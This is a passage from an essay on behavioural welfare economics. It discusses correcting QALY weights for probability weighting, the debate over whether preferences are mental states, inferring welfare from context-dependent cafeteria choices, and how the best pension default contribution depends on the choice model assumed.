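After these individual corrections, the standard gamble and the time trade-off no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states tested. This is the best result so far for the correction, but the two methods could agree and both give weights that are too low. The mildest state had a corrected time trade-off weight of 0.49, whereas the official Dutch value is 0.876. In a separate paper, *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) warn that the correction may simply squeeze all the weights towards the middle of the scale, which would make the methods agree whatever people preferred.

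A better test compares the corrected weights with other choices by the same people. *Testing the Predictive Validity of the Time Trade-Off and the Standard Gamble* did this with a ranking task and a choice task. The corrected standard gamble matched people's preferences best in decisions that involved risk, and the time trade-off matched them best in decisions that didn't. So the correction captures something beyond the original answers, but the best weight still depends on the kind of decision.

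### What a lower number does to treatment priorities

In an example from Lipman and colleagues, a treatment costs €20,000 a year and restores people with a moderate impairment to full health for 30 years. The uncorrected standard gamble gives the impaired state a weight of 0.706, so each year of treatment gains 0.294 QALYs, at a cost of €68,027 per QALY. With the corrected weight of 0.456, each year gains 0.544 QALYs, at a cost of €36,765 per QALY. A health service that paid up to €50,000 per QALY would reject the treatment on the first calculation and fund it on the second.

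The correction can also change how two treatments compare. Suppose two groups of patients have the same mild impairment. One treatment would cure the first group, and another would stop the second from getting much worse. On the uncorrected standard gamble weights in *QALYs without bias?*, the cure gains 0.25 QALYs a year and the prevention gains 0.23, so they are about equally valuable. On the corrected weights, the cure gains 0.49 and the prevention only 0.19.

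Cures do so well because the correction lowers the weights of impaired states but leaves full health at 1. If someone would accept at most a 5% risk of death to be cured, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give their current health a weight of 0.76, so its gap below full health grows from 0.05 to 0.24. Lipman and colleagues say it is unclear whether this wider gap reflects what people want or is a by-product of the method.

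A health service that used a weight of 0.57 for arthritis instead of 0.85 would have less reason to extend the lives of people whose arthritis it couldn't cure. At 0.85, ten more years of life with arthritis are worth 8.5 QALYs, and curing someone who would have lived those ten years anyway is worth 1.5. At 0.57, the figures are 5.7 and 4.3.

As of 2019, no country had adopted the correction in its guidelines for economic evaluation. Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *A Feasible Estimation of a "Corrected" EQ-5D Social Tariff*, have since shown that it can be done on a national scale by interviewing 1,676 people in Spain. They corrected for probability weighting and for the tendency to value later years less, but not for loss aversion. Some weights rose, including the highest, which went from 0.853 to 0.873 on the time trade-off. So the choice of which biases to correct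 can affect whether a weight rises or falls.

### Preferences in the mind or in the choices

This leaves open what the number measures. Mentalists think a preference is a real state of mind that helps cause choices, while behaviourists think talk of preferences only redescribes patterns in choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also can't observe directly but have good reason to believe in.

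Dietrich and List argue mainly against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's case for a "mindless economics", which holds that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory and that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory. They reply that a theory's evidence differs from its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices, since scientists often find new ways to observe things. A mentalist can therefore ask our patient why she wanted an 85% chance and treat what she says as evidence.

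Behaviourism has an obvious difficulty with beliefs. If the patient thought that "full health" meant a cure lasting only a year, we would learn little about her arthritis from her answer, so we need to know what she thought she was choosing between. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts a limited mentalism about the options but argues that economists can still interpret preference as essentially behavioural. This seems a fair answer to the objection, since needing to know how the patient understood the options doesn't make her preference a mental state.

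A harder objection to answer is that economists often explain a choice by saying the person preferred that option, which explains very little if her preference is just the pattern of her choices. Behaviourists may reply that their view keeps economics independent of disputed psychological theories. But a mentalist can be just as cautious by defining a preference as whatever state plays a certain role in causing choices, without saying how the brain produces it.

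The correction makes much more sense to a mentalist, who thinks there is something behind the patient's answer to recover, than to a behaviourist. A behaviourist can prefer prospect theory to expected utility as a summary of people's answers, because the theories predict different answers to further questions. But a strict behaviourist cannot say that 0.57 is how good the patient really finds life with arthritis and that the rest of her answer is distortion, because this goes beyond any pattern in her choices.

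According to Dietrich and List, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that a mentalist interpretation of decision theory suits explanation and a behaviourist one suits advice. If he is right, an adviser should check whether the patient's choices are consistent but has no hidden utility to uncover, so his view is awkward for people who use the correction.

Even mentalists can't assume there is one utility to uncover. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues asked people the ordinary time trade-off question and also a version in which both options came with a 50% chance of death. Because the risk is the same for both options, it should cancel out under expected utility, with or without probability weights. Yet the answers differed significantly for eight to twelve of the eighteen health states, depending on the statistical test. Some researchers think people have one utility function for risky choices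 and another for riskless ones. If they are right, monism about true preferences fails even for one person's view of one illness.

### Formulas that nobody could follow

To reach her answer using prospect theory, the patient would have to raise 0.85 to the power 0.61, do something similar for the chance of death with a different exponent, and multiply the results by the sizes of her gain and loss. Economists have long defended expected utility against the complaint that people don't do such sums with Friedman's argument that people need only behave as if they did. Behavioural economists often reject that defence and say their own models are better because they describe how people actually think.

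Moscati replies that the behavioural models are also too demanding, and so need the same defence. Prospect theory keeps the multiplying and adding of expected utility, and makes the arithmetic harder with decision weights. He says the same about heuristic models, which replace utility maximisation with simple rules of thumb that their supporters believe people really follow.

His argument is strongest against the claim that people actually calculate the formulas. A patient's nervous system might still produce roughly the pattern the weighting formula describes without calculating exponents, much as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation. But then the formula describes only the result, and almost any process could produce it.

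Moscati thinks economists can keep using these models without becoming behaviourists. He thinks terms such as "utility" and "decision weight" help to explain choices, and that economists can use them without claiming they stand for anything real. He calls this "as-if mentalism", and applies it only to describing choices, not to advising people.

Correcting the patient's answer, however, means using a description of her choices to give advice. If the weighting function is only a useful fiction, an analyst can't justify removing it by saying that her mind turned 85% into 65% and the correction turns it back. The analyst could still argue that corrected weights predict her other choices better, or make different methods agree. Those are good reasons to use the formula to describe her, but they don't show that she would be better off if her doctor followed the corrected number.

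### Mistake or concern

The correction assumes that probability weighting is an error to remove, not part of what the patient cares about. This is a value judgment, and any attempt to remove errors from choices involves one. It is easy to miss here because it is made by including w(p) in one calculation and leaving it out of the next. Loss aversion raises the same issue. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman and colleagues explicitly decline to call loss aversion irrational, and in *The Corrective Approach* they suggest that a health service might want to give extra credit for preventing losses of health.

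A decision weight of 0.65 could mean at least two things. The patient may have a poor sense of how likely 85% is, or she may understand it and give extra weight to the possibility of dying. The interviewer could ask her how many of 1,000 patients would survive. If she says 650, she has misjudged the risk, and her doctor should correct her. If she says 850 and still wants an 85% chance, she understands the risk, and if Buchak is right about attitudes to risk, she needn't be making a mistake.

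But her answer probably reflects more than her considered attitude to death. *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble* found that people gave significantly higher values when researchers described the same gamble by its chance of failure instead of its chance of success. Few patients would say on reflection that the wording should affect whether they have an operation. The doctor can show her both descriptions and ask again, which is close to the kind of session that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker preferred to their own formula.

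If she still wants an 85% chance after that, the case for overriding her depends on how the number will be used. Oliver argues that the weights should include people's attitudes to risk because health care involves risk. This is persuasive when she is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, because she will take the gamble only once and may die. It is much less persuasive when a health service is comparing a painkiller with a walking aid. Neither is likely to kill her, so her fear of dying in a gamble shouldn't make her arthritis look milder than she finds it. For that comparison, the service has good reason to remove her attitude to risk from the number, or to use the time trade-off, which doesn't ask her about risk.

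## The cafeteria and whether choices can show welfare without value judgments

Economists usually decide whether a change makes someone better or worse off by asking what that person would choose. This method works poorly when people's choices depend on things that don't seem to matter to them. A doctor who suspects that the wording of a question swayed a patient can reword it and ask again, but a cafeteria director has to set out the food before anyone arrives. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, so the director will influence what they eat however the food is arranged. The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this problem famous in 2003. An employer who picks a default pension contribution faces a similar problem.

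Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a cafeteria customer, Joe, who can have cream cake or fruit. Joe takes whichever is more prominent and would pay a little extra for it. The cafeteria's director wants to do what is best for him, so she needs to know whether he is better off with cake or fruit.

### Revealed preference as a welfare standard

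In revealed preference theory, someone who chooses x when y is available shows that she prefers x. Welfare economists add that getting what she prefers makes her better off. The economist Douglas Bernheim sets out the assumptions behind this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016): each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgments come from coherent and stable preferences, and we try to benefit ourselves when we choose. If all three are true, an economist can tell whether Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose.

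Joe's choices violate the second assumption, because they reveal a preference for whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. He isn't indifferent between them either, since he would pay extra for the one at the front.

Redescribing the options, as a monist might with Tversky's gambles, doesn't help the director. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different goods, Joe's choices are consistent. But she has to decide between giving him cake at the front and fruit at the front, and no arrangement of the counter offers him that choice.

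Experiments have found many choices like Joe's. In one from 1990, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Infante and colleagues accept that such a gap seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Some mistakes are easier to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive tariff, we can call this a mistake because we can rank the tariffs by price, whereas we have no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

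### What Joe would choose without error

Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification. An economist removes the errors from a person's choices and treats the "latent" preferences that remain as the measure of that person's welfare. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker apply the same idea mathematically when they correct patients' answers about risk.

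To apply purification to Joe, we have to work out what he would choose if he made no errors. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but never overlooks, forgets or miscalculates anything and has complete self-control. If SuperReasoner took the fruit wherever it was displayed, the director could conclude that Joe's latent preference is for fruit.

But SuperReasoner may be no more consistent than Joe. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, and there may be no correct way to do it. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dish is at the front. If his reasons don't favour either dish, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that feeling, and purification then leaves the director with Joe's original choices.

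The philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of preference seems at first to rule this out. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) holds that to prefer something is to rank it higher after considering everything relevant. If the cake's position is irrelevant, SuperReasoner can't prefer the cake because of where it is. Infante and colleagues reply that SuperReasoner may have no preference and still have to eat something. A purifier could insist that a fully rational person would make up a ranking to fill the gap, but a ranking made up by an imaginary person is not a preference hidden in Joe.

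Reflection by a real expert doesn't settle which choice was the error either. Leonard Savage, who helped found expected utility theory, first responded to Allais's lotteries with the inconsistent choices Allais had predicted. He then redescribed the lotteries as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, changed one of his two choices and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this reasoning led to the only correct answer, since he could also have restored consistency by changing the other choice.

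Infante and colleagues also object that purification rests on an implausible psychology, in which a person is a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Economists who use it explain people's errors in great detail but offer no psychological account of the error-free reasoning underneath. Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent could be "System 2", Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, reflective thinking. Reflective thinking, they argue, evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to help it when it gets into difficulty, so we have no reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

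This is a strong argument against assuming that everyone has coherent latent preferences, but some people do have them about some things. Suppose another customer has diabetes, has firmly decided to give up cake, and takes it only when it is the first thing he sees. Using purification, the director would conclude that this customer is better off with fruit, which seems right. The method works for him because, unlike Joe, he has already made up his mind.

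### Solving for preferences with a model

Another approach is to assume a particular choice rule and work backwards from people's choices to their preferences. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant modelled choices from lists, such as the names on a ballot paper, where people favour options near the top. One simple rule is to take the first option that is good enough.

If Joe chooses this way, the director learns that cake and fruit are both good enough for him, but not which is better. She can learn more by putting liquorice at the front. If Joe walks past it, it isn't good enough, so he must like both cake and fruit better than liquorice.

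Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a different process, in which people first narrow their options by category and then take the one they like best. If Joe considers only the food at the front, the director can put both dishes there and see which he takes. Bernheim similarly suggests showing people two options in positions that give neither an advantage. Either test would produce a clear answer, but it would add a third situation to the two in which Joe has already chosen. The director needs a reason, such as the assumed process, to treat the new choice as the one that counts.

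The answer can also depend on small details of the model. Suppose a customer called Ann takes the cake 90 per cent of the time when it is at the front, and 40 per cent of the time when the fruit is. Assume noisy rationality with β set to 1, and let a dish gain some extra appeal from being at the front. If g is how much more Ann likes cake than fruit, her choices imply

g + (cake's gain from the front) = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

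g − (fruit's gain from the front) = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

These are two equations with three unknowns, so the director needs another assumption.

| Assumption about the front position | Inferred g | Ann's preference |
|---|---|---|
| It helps both dishes equally | 0.90 | Cake |
| It helps only the cake | −0.41 | Fruit |
| It helps only the fruit | 2.20 | Cake, by a wide margin |

All three assumptions fit Ann's choices exactly. Cream cake could easily gain more than fruit does from being where people can see and smell it, so the first assumption is not necessarily the most neutral, though its symmetry may make it look that way.

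Bernheim shows that people can agree completely on how someone chooses and still disagree about her welfare. In his example, a person picks the option with the highest score s among those whose score u is above a threshold. Norman thinks that u measures how much she likes an option and s how noticeable it is, so she takes the most noticeable of the options she likes well enough. Norma thinks that u measures how noticeable an option is and s how much the person likes it, so she takes the option she likes best among those she notices. Their daughter Felicity thinks that s and u are two conflicting sets of preferences. Suppose the person takes cake when the fruit also passes the threshold. Norma concludes that she likes cake better, but Norman thinks she may like fruit better and have taken the cake because it was more noticeable.

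Someone who accepts Felicity's view doesn't have to pick one set of preferences. Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, treat choices as compromises between several preferences that a person holds at once. Different sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman calculate upper and lower bounds on how much a change helps or harms the person. They don't have to choose among the explanations, but they still assume that the person's choices are compromises.

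### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that doesn't need a full model of how people choose. They first discard choices that are clearly mistakes. They then rank x above y only if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses y when x is available. They leave all other pairs unranked.

For Joe, their rule leaves cake and fruit unranked, because he sometimes takes each when he could have had the other. If he never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, the rule ranks cake and fruit above it.

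The rule can still put limits on how much the arrangement matters. Suppose Joe would pay up to 30 cents extra for whichever dish is at the front. If the director took 40 cents off the fruit, Joe would choose it even with the cake at the front, so the rule ranks discounted fruit above full-price cake. It also ranks discounted cake above full-price fruit. On this measure, the difference between cake and fruit is worth at most 30 cents to Joe either way. If moving the dishes cost the cafeteria more than that per customer, the director could leave them where they are without knowing which Joe prefers.

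The first step, discarding mistakes, can change the result. Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, which is circular if they also infer those preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim therefore defines a mistake as a choice in which someone misunderstands her options or their consequences, despite having the information she needs, and would choose differently in a situation where she understood them. His example is American visitors to London who look the wrong way and step into traffic. An observer can tell that they misunderstood what would happen without knowing much about their preferences.

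Suppose the director asks customers what was on the counter and finds that Joe always notices the cake, because it is tall, but never notices the fruit when it is behind the cake. She can then discard his choices of cake as mistakes, since he takes the fruit whenever he notices both, and the rule now ranks fruit above cake.

Bernheim wants strong evidence before an economist discards any choice as evidence of welfare. In 2009, Raj Chetty and colleagues reported that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the purchases made with the full price on the tag as showing what shoppers wanted. Bernheim objects that shoppers in the same study knew about the tax when asked. They may have forgotten it at the shelf, which would be a mistake. But the new tags may instead have made them think about handing money to the government, and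 so changed what they cared about at that moment, which would not be a mistake.

### Thoma's defence

If Joe's choices depend on the arrangement of the counter, we need a reason to think that his welfare depends only on what he eats. The economist Robert Sugden thinks that Bernheim and Rangel, like the purifiers, have difficulty giving one, even though their rule leaves some options unranked. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends the rule but accepts much of Sugden's criticism of purification.

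Thoma argues that purifiers face a dilemma. If latent preferences are real states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against her own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are instead the preferences people would have in ideal conditions, they may tell us little about what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything would not want to read to learn, but that is no reason to take books away from someone who knows little.

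Her solution is to base welfare on desires instead of preferences between whole options. Joe wants food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and he combines these desires into a preference only when he has to choose. Bernheim has a similar view, which is why he regards "true preferences" as fictions. Suppose we score the dishes out of ten for how well they satisfy two of Joe's desires:

| Dish | Taste | Health |
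|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 2 |
| Fruit | 6 | 8 |
| Liquorice | 2 | 1 |

If taste has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, cake beats fruit only when w is more than two-thirds. Joe's desires may not be precise enough to fix w. Perhaps seeing the cake first makes him think about taste and raises w to 0.8, while seeing the fruit first lowers it to 0.5. Thoma holds that neither choice is then a mistake, and that there is no fact about which dish serves his desires better overall. Because liquorice loses at every weight, the rule can rank it below the others and leave cake and fruit unranked, without assuming an inner rational agent.

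This is a convincing answer to Sugden's objection, but the rule can leave cake and fruit unranked for two different reasons, both of which Thoma recognises. Joe's desires may not determine a ranking, or they may determine one that the director lacks the evidence to find. In the first case, she can arrange the counter as she likes without acting against his interests. In the second, one arrangement may be worse for him, so she has a reason to investigate.

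Thoma herself raises another difficulty. Discarding mistaken choices means overruling people about how to get what they want, though not about what to want. Some people defer to others' choices out of respect for their freedom, even when those choices are bad for the person choosing. It isn't clear why they should stop when someone has merely picked the wrong means.

### Valuing opportunity instead

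Sugden avoids ranking cake and fruit. According to his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when she gets new options and keeps all her old ones. He addresses his advice to citizens, not to a director who wants to improve people's lives. Citizens may want their choices respected even though they know those choices depend on context.

Both arrangements of the counter offer Joe cake and fruit, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It counts adding yoghurt as an improvement and removing the fruit as a loss. But if the director replaces the fruit with yoghurt, Joe gains one option and loses another, and the criterion doesn't determine whether the change is an improvement. Thoma therefore doubts that it is any more helpful than Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which is also incomplete but at least ranks some dishes.

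A bigger problem is that some people want fewer options. Bernheim mentions a man on a diet who becomes irritated when he has to turn down tempting food. He might happily walk further to a cafeteria with no cake. Sugden could say that the man should be free to choose that cafeteria, which is a good answer if there is one nearby. But if there is only one cafeteria, adding cake to its menu counts as a gain for the man under Sugden's approach, even though he would pay to avoid it. Sugden also makes a value judgment when he says openly that opportunity matters.

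### Five ways in which choices leave welfare open

In *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, Kolmar (2026) argues that revealed preference theory and its behavioural extensions can't avoid value judgments. Much of their appeal is that they seem to measure welfare without assuming anything about what people ought to value. He claims that no version can be both neutral in this way and determinate enough to rank options by welfare. Kolmar names five respects in which behaviour doesn't determine welfare, and the cafeteria offers a plausible example of each.

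*Partitioning the alternatives* means deciding what counts as the same option. Joe is inconsistent if cake at the front and cake at the back count as one option, but not if they count as two. Bernheim admits that his own method needs such a decision. He suggests asking people what they care about, and leaving out features of the choosing itself so that the results are useful to whoever has to choose for them.

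*The preference domain* is what someone's preferences are about. Suppose Joe takes the fruit because the person behind him wants the last slice of cake. The same choice makes him better off if his welfare includes satisfying his wish to be kind, but it may be a sacrifice if his welfare includes only what happens to him.

Whether we infer that Ann prefers cake or fruit depends on the choice rule we assume, including how an item's position at the front affects her choice.

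*The social technology* can be read as the arrangements through which people's actions lead to outcomes. In a busy cafeteria, reaching for the fruit at the back may hold up the queue. If Joe takes the cake to avoid this, he is choosing between "cake" and "fruit and annoyed colleagues". An economist who doesn't know about the queue will conclude that he prefers cake to fruit.

*The phenomenological mapping* leads from preferences to experience. Bernheim describes a party guest who says that wine would make her happier but takes a soft drink because she has to drive home. She gets what she prefers, but not what she would enjoy most. An economist who uses her choice to measure her welfare has to decide whether welfare is about getting what she wants or about how she feels.

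Kolmar adds, as a sixth problem, that people sometimes choose things they have never experienced. If the director offers durian for the first time, Joe's decision to try it shows her what he expects it to be like, and he may find after one bite that he was wrong.

### Does this make the theory objectivist?

Subjectivists about welfare think that what is good for someone depends on her own attitudes, while objectivists think that some things are good for her regardless of them. Kolmar concludes that when economists use revealed preference theory to judge welfare, the theory is presented as subjectivist but is actually objectivist, because they have to build claims about what is good for people into its assumptions. He calls this the collapse thesis.

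The first part of his argument, that welfare rankings need commitments that don't come from choices, seems right. Even Bernheim and Rangel's modest conclusion that Joe is better off with cake than liquorice depends on trusting his choices and ignoring where the dishes were. An economist can't avoid such commitments by reporting only the conclusions shared by every possible set of assumptions. One possible assumption is that Joe always chooses what is worse for him. She is left with no ranking if she includes it, and if she leaves it out, she has made a judgment about Joe, even if nearly everyone would accept it.

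However, some of the assumptions the director needs are factual. She can find out by watching whether reaching for the fruit holds up the queue. Whether Joe noticed the fruit is also a question of fact. Such facts don't settle what his welfare consists in, but they leave her with fewer value judgments to make.

The collapse thesis is harder to accept. Suppose an economist assumes that Joe's welfare doesn't depend on where the cake stood. She may assume this because she thinks the position of food is never part of anyone's good, or because she thinks Joe, like most people, doesn't care about it. We can tell which by asking what she would do if Joe understood the question and said he did care. If she would change her assumption, she is relying on his attitudes, as a subjectivist should. If she would keep it whatever he said, Kolmar's description fits her.

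Kolmar could reply that this only moves the problem. Joe may give one answer when he is hungry and another after lunch, and the economist has to decide which answer counts. If she chooses the answer he gives on calm reflection, she is relying on a principle that Joe didn't supply. This is true, but every subjectivist needs some such principle. Subjectivists may claim that a person's good depends on her considered attitudes, but her attitudes don't make that claim true. If holding that view made someone an objectivist, there could be no subjectivists, and saying that economists had become objectivists would be no special criticism of them.

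His charge is most convincing when economists rank options that a person's own attitudes don't rank. If Thoma is right, nothing Joe wants determines whether cake or fruit is better for him. A purifier who says that Joe "really" prefers fruit is either ranking them arbitrarily or relying on her own view that health matters more than pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by leaving the pair unranked. So the threat of objectivism grows as an economist ranks more such pairs, and it is a better objection to complete rankings than to the whole method.

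In most other cases, economists need only state their commitments. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that theorists should be explicit about the values they use to define welfare, and warn that defining it in advance may mean ignoring what the people concerned value. They propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices determine what is good for them. In their version, this holds only when the person is aware of the irrelevant things that influence the choice. The director could follow this advice by telling Joe that he always takes the dish at the front and seeing what he does next. He might start taking the fruit. He might also carry on as before, and she would then have less reason to call his choices mistakes.

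Infante and colleagues would also allow an economist to tidy up someone's choices to fit a simple model, as long as the economist doesn't claim to have discovered what the person really wants. They call this regularisation and compare it to recording one home address for a person who has two. A map of unemployment may need one address per person, but recording only one doesn't imply that the person has only one home.

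The director still has to put something at the front. If she chooses the fruit because she thinks her customers' health matters more than a treat, she can tell them so, and Joe can argue with her. But if she tells him she has corrected for his bias towards cake, he will probably assume she has found out something about him rather than made a value judgment.

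## Pension defaults and how the best policy changes with the model

An employer who sets up a pension plan has much the same problem as the cafeteria director, because the employer must decide what happens to workers who never say how much they want to save. In the United States the usual plan is a 401(k), into which a worker pays a percentage of her salary before tax. Many employers match her contributions up to a cap, for example by adding 50 cents for each dollar she pays in, up to 6 per cent of her salary. The default is the percentage she contributes if she does nothing.

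Employers traditionally set the default pension contribution at zero. According to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 40 per cent of private-industry workers now belong to plans with automatic enrolment, which means a default above zero. A 2022 law requires most new plans to enrol workers automatically.

### How much a default changes saving

Defaults have a large effect at first. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 per cent match would.

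Much of the effect of automatic enrolment on savings fades. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from over 100 American plans and a panel of British workers. Automatic enrolment clearly raised contributions after 12 months. After 36 months the average gain was modest, but savings were still much less unequal. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) notes that between about 20 and 75 per cent of the workers in an earlier version of Choukhmane's study opted out, depending on how long they had been in the job.

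*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) also takes into account that workers often change jobs, withdraw their savings when they leave, and opt out of automatic increases. It estimates that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run. Reuter adds in a review that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

### Four reasons to stay at the default

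In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011, revised until 2015) compared several explanations of why workers stay at the default. Suppose a worker called Ruth earns $40,000 and her employer's default contribution rate is 3 per cent. She would pick 6 per cent if choosing took no effort, and the change would be worth $500 to her, but she stays at 3 per cent.

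Ruth may dislike the paperwork so much that she would rather lose the $500. In that case she is getting what she wants, all things considered.

She may be procrastinating. If she gives future benefits half the weight of today's effort, she treats paperwork that costs her $300 as if it cost $600, so she puts it off. She may also believe, every week, that she will do it next week. If asked a month in advance, she would have agreed to fill in the form. Many economists treat the advance choice as what she really wants, but Bernheim and colleagues point out that people may think too abstractly about distant choices and appreciate an experience properly only when it happens.

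A third possibility is that Ruth has never thought about her pension, because the stakes never seemed high enough. If so, her staying at 3 per cent is very weak evidence of how much she wants to save.

Finally, the default may act as an anchor. Ruth would have written 6 per cent on a blank form, but she takes the 3 per cent default as a starting point or a recommendation and decides that 4 per cent is about right. Unlike the other three explanations, which concern only whether she acts on her ideal rate, anchoring changes that rate, so it is unclear whether her real preference is 6 or 4 per cent.

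### What opting out would have to cost

Bernheim and colleagues fitted their models to the contributions of newly eligible workers at a chemicals company, an insurer and a food company, all of which had changed their defaults. Each company matched contributions up to 6 per cent of salary, the chemicals company dollar for dollar and the others at 50 cents on the dollar. The researchers estimated how much workers valued contributions partly from the number who saved exactly 6 per cent, where the matching stopped. They then used the number who stayed at the default to estimate how much value workers would give up to avoid opting out.

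If the cost of opting out is the only reason workers stay with the default, that cost must be very large for many of them. About 40 per cent of workers acted as if opting out were free. For the rest, at a salary of $40,000, the cost would have to average more than $3,200, with a median of more than $2,200. Bernheim and colleagues find it hard to believe that a typical employee would turn down even a hundred dollars to avoid choosing a contribution rate.

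Procrastination can explain the same choices with a smaller cost, but only under odd assumptions. Bernheim and colleagues assumed that the real cost was 1 per cent of the apparent one, or roughly $25 to $30. Workers who understood their own habits would then have to give the future a weight of 0.01, far below the typical estimate of about 0.75. Workers with a weight of 0.75 would have to remain almost certain that they were about to act, even after a year of not acting.

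When Bernheim and colleagues added anchoring to the model, the average cost fell to $54 and the median to $37. They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation, and the shape of the data is some evidence for it. If opting out is costly, workers whose ideal rate is close to the default stay at the default, which leaves a gap on either side of the spike there. An anchor pulls everyone towards the default, so it leaves no gap.

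Goldin and Reck (2020) are less convinced. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, they reply that the model with anchoring fits better partly because it has an extra parameter to adjust. They also cite studies of pensions, charitable gifts and taxi tips in which fewer people chose a given option when the default was close to it, although anchoring implies that more people should choose it.

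Choukhmane estimates the cost at about $250. Choukhmane explains that this is far below the earlier estimates in the thousands because workers who save too little now can make up for it later, so they lose less by not changing their contributions. Estimates of the cost of filling in one form therefore range from $54 to over $3,200, depending on what else the model includes.

### The best default under each model

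Bernheim and colleagues compared defaults using Bernheim and Rangel's rule from the cafeteria example. Here the rule gives upper and lower bounds on what a default is worth to workers.

| Model and standard of welfare | Best default |
|---|---|
| Opt-out cost, procrastination or inattention, with matching | 6% at all three companies |
| The same models without matching, on most standards | 12–13%, 0–1% and 4–5% at the three companies |
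| Anchoring, judged by choices made under a zero default | 0% |
| Anchoring, judged by choices made under the highest default | The highest rate allowed |
| Anchoring, judged by choices made without any default | 6% for workers alone, 0% once others' costs count |

The results in the first row agree even though one standard counts an apparent cost of thousands of dollars in full and another ignores 99 per cent of it. The workers who opt out are mostly those for whom it costs little, so it hardly matters how we count their costs. The models also agree about which rate each worker would choose if she opted out. For many workers that rate is exactly 6 per cent, and a 6 per cent default gives it to them without their having to opt out.

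With anchoring, the models no longer give the same answer about what workers want. If opting out costs nothing, workers' choices will make whatever default the employer picks look best, whether it is 9 per cent or 2 per cent. At the chemicals company, without employer matching, raising the default from zero to 15 per cent costs workers 2.35 per cent of income by one standard and gains them 2.89 per cent by another. Bernheim and colleagues therefore conclude that "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal", depending on the theory and the standard of welfare.

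They still find fairly robust support for two rates. One is the highest rate the employer matches, for the reasons above. The other is zero, for which they give two arguments.

In the first argument, Bernheim and colleagues assume anchoring and judge welfare by what workers would choose on a blank form. By that standard, a zero default costs workers only 0.15 to 0.39 per cent of their pay compared with a 6 per cent default, or $60 to $156 a year for Ruth and her colleagues. Since a higher default costs the employer matching contributions and the government tax revenue, they conclude that zero is best for society. This is plausible, but they did not measure those costs, and the conclusion holds only if a dollar counts equally whether a worker or her employer gets it.

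The second argument is that only a zero default ensures that the plan leaves nobody worse off than with no plan. Under a 3 per cent default, someone who wants to save nothing must either save or fill in a form. But "no plan" is only one possible starting point. If a firm already has a 6 per cent default, cutting it to zero would harm workers who want the match but would never get round to claiming it.

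### One number instead of several models

Goldin and Reck don't try to find out which explanation is right. They describe a worker by her ideal rate, the apparent cost c of opting out, and the share q of that cost that she would really bear. If she opts out,

welfare = u(the rate she chooses) − q × c

The value of q is 1 if the cost is real effort, 0 if she keeps the default out of habit or oversight, and equal to the weight she gives the future if she procrastinates and knows it. Anchoring needs separate treatment because it changes the rate she chooses. We can infer c from choices, but not q. In *Rationalizations and mistakes* (2018), Goldin and Reck describe an apparent cost as either an actual loss or a convenient modelling device, which is a fiction in Vaihinger's sense.

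They also consider setting no default and requiring new employees to state a contribution rate as a condition of employment. If q is low enough, this is the best policy, because everyone gets her ideal rate with little real burden. If q is high enough, it is the worst, because it forces people to make a choice they had good reason to avoid.

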